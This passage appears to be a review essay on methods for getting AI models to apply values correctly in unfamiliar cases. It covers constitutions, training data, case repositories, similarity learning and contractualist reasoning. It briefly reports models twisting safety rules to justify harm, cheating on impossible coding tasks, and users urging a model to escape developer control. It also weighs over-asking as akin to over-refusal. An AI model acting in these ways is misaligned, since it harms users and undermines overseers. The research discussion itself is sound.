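Outside these experiments, Anthropic also relies on giving models reasons. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the company wants from Claude. According to Li and colleagues, one idea behind the document is that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't cover. The opposing view is that values are too vague to constrain a model in strange situations, and that more detailed rules would do better.

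One experiment compared three versions of a document with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added explanations, and the third replaced the explanations with more detailed subrules of the same length. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a safety rule to justify harm. In one Qwen model, the rate of this behaviour fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and 12% with subrules. In the other, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and 2% with subrules. This is modest support for Anthropic's view. A more relevant test for atypical cases would use situations that none of the subrules anticipated, where explanations should have the advantage.

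In an earlier paper, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether one general principle could replace a detailed list. They had a model compare pairs of answers using written principles, then trained preference models (another name for reward models) on its choices. One set of principles targeted five traits, including a stated desire for power and a tendency to take risks, while the alternative was roughly to do what is best for humanity. The preference model trained with the general principle did almost as well at discouraging the five traits, and it was better than one trained on human feedback at detecting ordinary harmful answers. Only large models managed this, and detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

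A model given a principle that short has to interpret it almost entirely from what it learned in pretraining. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, warns that the model will interpret "good for humanity" using whatever views are common in its training text, and that developers may struggle to tell which views those are before release. This hardly matters for the inspection in May, because nearly everyone agrees about it, but in the case of the carmaker's airbags the model would be choosing a moral theory that no one had approved.

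### Choosing the data

A more direct answer to premise 2 is to collect the missing cases. *Broadening the training set for alignment* describes two ways to do this. Developers can add new kinds of decision, such as what to do when a user argues that the model should escape its developer's control. They can also vary irrelevant details, as robotics researchers did when they randomized the colours of simulated walls so that a drone would cope with real ones. The post warns that a capable system might reason its way out of values that conflict with the rest of its training. It reports no new experiments.

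There is some evidence that varying irrelevant details in training helps. Kutasov and colleagues added tools and more elaborate instructions to training chats in which users made harmful requests. The tools were useless for the task, but behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster with them than without.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, ran a larger experiment at OpenAI. They wrote scenarios for 15 traits, such as honesty and fairness, in 12 areas of life, and made them difficult by including competing values or uncertain facts. Replacing 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these scenarios improved its results on 44 of 53 independent tests and made them significantly worse on three. Across all 53 tests, results improved by an average of 9.1 percentage points.

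They also trained a model whose special scenarios were all about health, and it improved on 17 of 19 tests that had nothing to do with health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. So developers don't need examples from every area of life. But the tests may have involved kinds of wrongdoing that the model had already seen in training. Medicine has its own half-truths and its own harms spread over many patients, and a model could have learned about both from the health scenarios. The comparison model also got no special scenarios, so the result doesn't show that hard scenarios work better than easy ones.

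If labels are expensive, developers can learn more from each one by choosing which pairs to label. In the earlier example, the two rules disagreed on 1% of pairs. Each of those pairs supplied 0.55 nats of evidence for the right rule, and the others supplied none, so a thousand random labels would give about 5.5 nats. If a developer could find a set of pairs where the rules disagreed on half, 20 labels would give as much. Statisticians call this active learning, and one common approach is to train several reward models and label the pairs they rank differently.

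Asking raters to label the pairs on which reward models disagree has two weaknesses. If every reward model has learned to penalize only actions with a visible victim, they will all score the invoices with the extra dollar as acceptable, and nobody will be asked to label them. Choosing informative pairs also magnifies the raters' mistakes. If raters usually side with the wrong rule on these pairs, the model will learn that rule from fewer labels.

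Liu and colleagues' persona vectors offer another way to find gaps. A developer can compute them before training, using only generic examples of following and violating a value. For example, a developer could compute one vector from plain lies and another from misleading truths, then add more training examples of misleading truths if the two vectors point in different directions. This would be a rough guide at best, because similarity between persona vectors explained less than half of the variation in the effects of training. The method is also untested within a single value.

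Developers can also learn more from each label by asking for the rater's reason. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two answers ask what this means, and the rater prefers the longer one because she finds the shorter one snarky. Without her reason, an observer might guess that she wanted more detail. Similarly, a rater who rejects the advertisement about the inspection could write "it hides that the car is dangerous", which would rule out a mere dislike of false statements as the reason.

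Bell and colleagues turn such reasons into general principles. They add principles drawn from people's statements about how AI should behave, because ordinary conversations seldom involve rare but serious harms. In a survey, people preferred the constitution made from these principles to one inferred from choices alone. Models trained on the two constitutions did about equally well on standard benchmarks, but the model trained on the preferred constitution emphasized ethics and safety more in its answers.

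### Looking up decided cases

Courts handle new situations partly by comparing them with old ones, and some researchers want AI systems to do the same. Feng, Chen and colleagues, in *Case Repositories*, a proposal from the University of Washington, describe how to build a store of decided cases in four steps:

1. Collect real questions from online forums.
2. Ask experts which facts affect how an AI should answer.
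3. Have a language model write variations that change those facts.
4. Ask members of the public which kinds of answer are appropriate, and let them improve the cases.

Researchers tried the early steps of this method on legal advice, in six workshops with 20 legal experts. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data. The experts wanted to know, among other things, whether the company's advertisers also collected data. The model then wrote three versions of the question, in which the advertisers collect no data, collect it separately, or share what they collect.

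A system with a store of past decisions behaves like the exemplar model of categories, and one unusual case in the store can be enough for it to get similar cases right. In *Case Law Grounding* (2023), a person or a language model looks up a set number of past decisions before making a new one. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) would also use precedents in training, to show what a principle means in practice.

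The proposal depends on finding the right precedent. A search for similar wording would probably match the advertisement about the inspection with honest advertisements that mention inspections. The experts' list of important facts is the most promising part of the proposal because it specifies which similarities matter. For used cars, the list might include what the seller left out, with variations from a scratch to a worn tyre to failing brakes.

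The last step could undo some of this. Feng and colleagues say that cases on which people take no firm stance may make poor precedents. Leaving them out is reasonable for a court, but it could remove the same atypical cases that developers already lose from preference data. The proposal doesn't include a test of whether the store improves a model's answers.

### Giving models a human sense of similarity

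Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tried to improve the sense of similarity itself. Their theory is easiest to see with two training cases and one new one. Measure scores from a neutral zero, and suppose the new case is equally similar to both old ones. The learner's prediction for the new case is then

ŷ = g(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p),

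where y₁ and y₂ are the scores of the old cases, g is the similarity of the new case to each of them, and p is their similarity to each other.

Suppose the old cases are two plain lies that people score at −40, and their similarity to each other is p = 0.5. Someone who sees the advertisement about the inspection as fairly similar to them (g = 0.6) will predict −32. A learner that sees little similarity (g = 0.1) will predict −5, almost neutral. Getting p wrong causes a smaller error here, since a learner that has g right (0.6) but thinks the two lies are nearly identical (p = 0.9) will predict −25.

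To test this, the researchers had people rate 50 short actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, for morality and for similarity to one another. They also got similarity ratings from 20 language and embedding models. Using one model's ratings at a time, a simple learning program learned the moral scores of 25 actions by trial and error, then chose among the other 25. The program made better choices on the new actions when the model's similarity ratings were closer to people's (a correlation of 0.63). The correlation was higher, at 0.77, when the researchers counted only similarities between old and new actions, as the theory predicts. For honesty, the two correlations were 0.41 and 0.60. The program's choices also improved when the researchers gradually replaced the models' ratings with people's, which is better evidence than a correlation that human-like similarity ratings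 cause better choices.

The effect was much weaker (a correlation of 0.10) when nine language models did the task themselves, partly because they chose almost no immoral actions to begin with. The actions came from a benchmark that favours clear cases, and the researchers did not select the new actions for being atypical. Even with better experiments, if people underrate a harm because it doesn't look like a typical one, a model with their sense of similarity will probably underrate it too.

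### What could everyone accept?

Contractualists hold that right and wrong depend on what people could agree to. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every set of principles that allows it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. A model using this method would list the people affected, work out what each could object to, and look for a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. The buyer of the car could reasonably reject a principle that lets sellers use true statements to hide deadly faults, regardless of how much the advertisement looks like a lie.

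The method does less well with some other cases that differ from the typical wrong. Scanlon's version is usually read as comparing objections one person at a time. On that reading, a customer who loses a dollar has a weak complaint, even if 99,999 others share it, so she would have to object to being deceived instead. In the airbag case, the result depends on when we compare objections. Before any crash, every driver has reason to prefer B because it gives her a lower risk of dying. Afterwards, a driver killed by airbag B has as strong a complaint as one whom only B would have saved, and a strict comparison of individuals gives no reason to save the larger group. Contractualists disagree about which of these comparisons to use. Crayfish and people not yet born can't agree to anything, so someone has to speak for them.

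Evidence from models is scarce. Jin and colleagues tried a simple form of the idea by asking InstructGPT about a rule's purpose and who would gain or lose from breaking it, which raised its accuracy by only two points. Bell and colleagues borrow a related standard from Rawls, that a constitution should be acceptable to everyone it governs, but they use it to evaluate constitutions, not to train a model to reason this way. A model might also imagine the parties inaccurately, for example by giving the tenant's landlord a more reasonable motive than he has.

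### Knowing when to ask

All these methods try to get the model to the right answer. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) starts with a task that sounds easier, recognizing when a situation is unfamiliar in a way that affects what matters. The model could then stop and ask. In later stages, it would identify the relevant concepts so that it asks a useful question, and eventually it would extend its values with little help.

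Unfamiliarity alone is a poor signal that a model should ask a person for help, because almost every situation is new in some respect. A model selling a purple car with three previous owners may never have seen that combination, but it has no reason to ask for help unless something else is wrong, such as the owner asking it to leave out what the mechanic said.

Armstrong argues in *Value generalisation 2* that language models are good at discussing concepts once someone has chosen the right ones, but bad at noticing when the description itself is wrong. His example adapts the story of Diogenes, who mocked a definition of man as a featherless biped by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong told Claude Fable 5 that Diogenes was gripping a small pale fellow by the neck and arguing that he was too stupid to be human. The model replied that the fellow was clearly human. It noticed the resemblance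 to the old story but didn't suspect that the fellow was a chicken. A commenter objected that a person at the scene would see the bird, while the model had only a few words of description. The objection is fair, but a model acting for someone will often have only another person's description, and some of those people will be trying to mislead it.

No general system of this kind seems to exist yet. Armstrong reports that an algorithm called ACE learned to tell tanks from dark skies after training on pictures in which the two always appeared together. He concedes that an ordinary image model with enough data could probably pass the same test. GPT-5's confidence in its moral ratings was unrelated to its errors, so it is not a good enough warning sign either.

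Even a fairly good alarm could be a nuisance. Suppose an agent would make a serious moral mistake in one task out of 1,000, and its alarm catches 90% of these but also goes off in 5% of harmless tasks. Over 10,000 tasks, the agent would ask a person about nine real problems and 500 harmless tasks. If the person always answers correctly, the alarm is worthwhile only when a mistake is at least 57 times as bad as a question. If she gets tired of the questions and starts approving everything, so that only half the real warnings help, a mistake has to be 113 times as bad. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of harmless tasks would leave about 19 questions, nearly half of them about real problems.

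The right threshold for asking also depends on the stakes. If a mistake has probability p and would do harm c, and asking a question imposes a burden k, asking is worthwhile when pc > k. An agent should therefore ask about failing brakes on much weaker suspicion than about a scratch, but it can apply this rule only if it already knows that the brakes matter more. Asking too often has much the same effect on users as refusing too often, because the work doesn't get done. The person asked also may not know the answer to some questions, such as whether an unfamiliar way of influencing people counts as manipulation.
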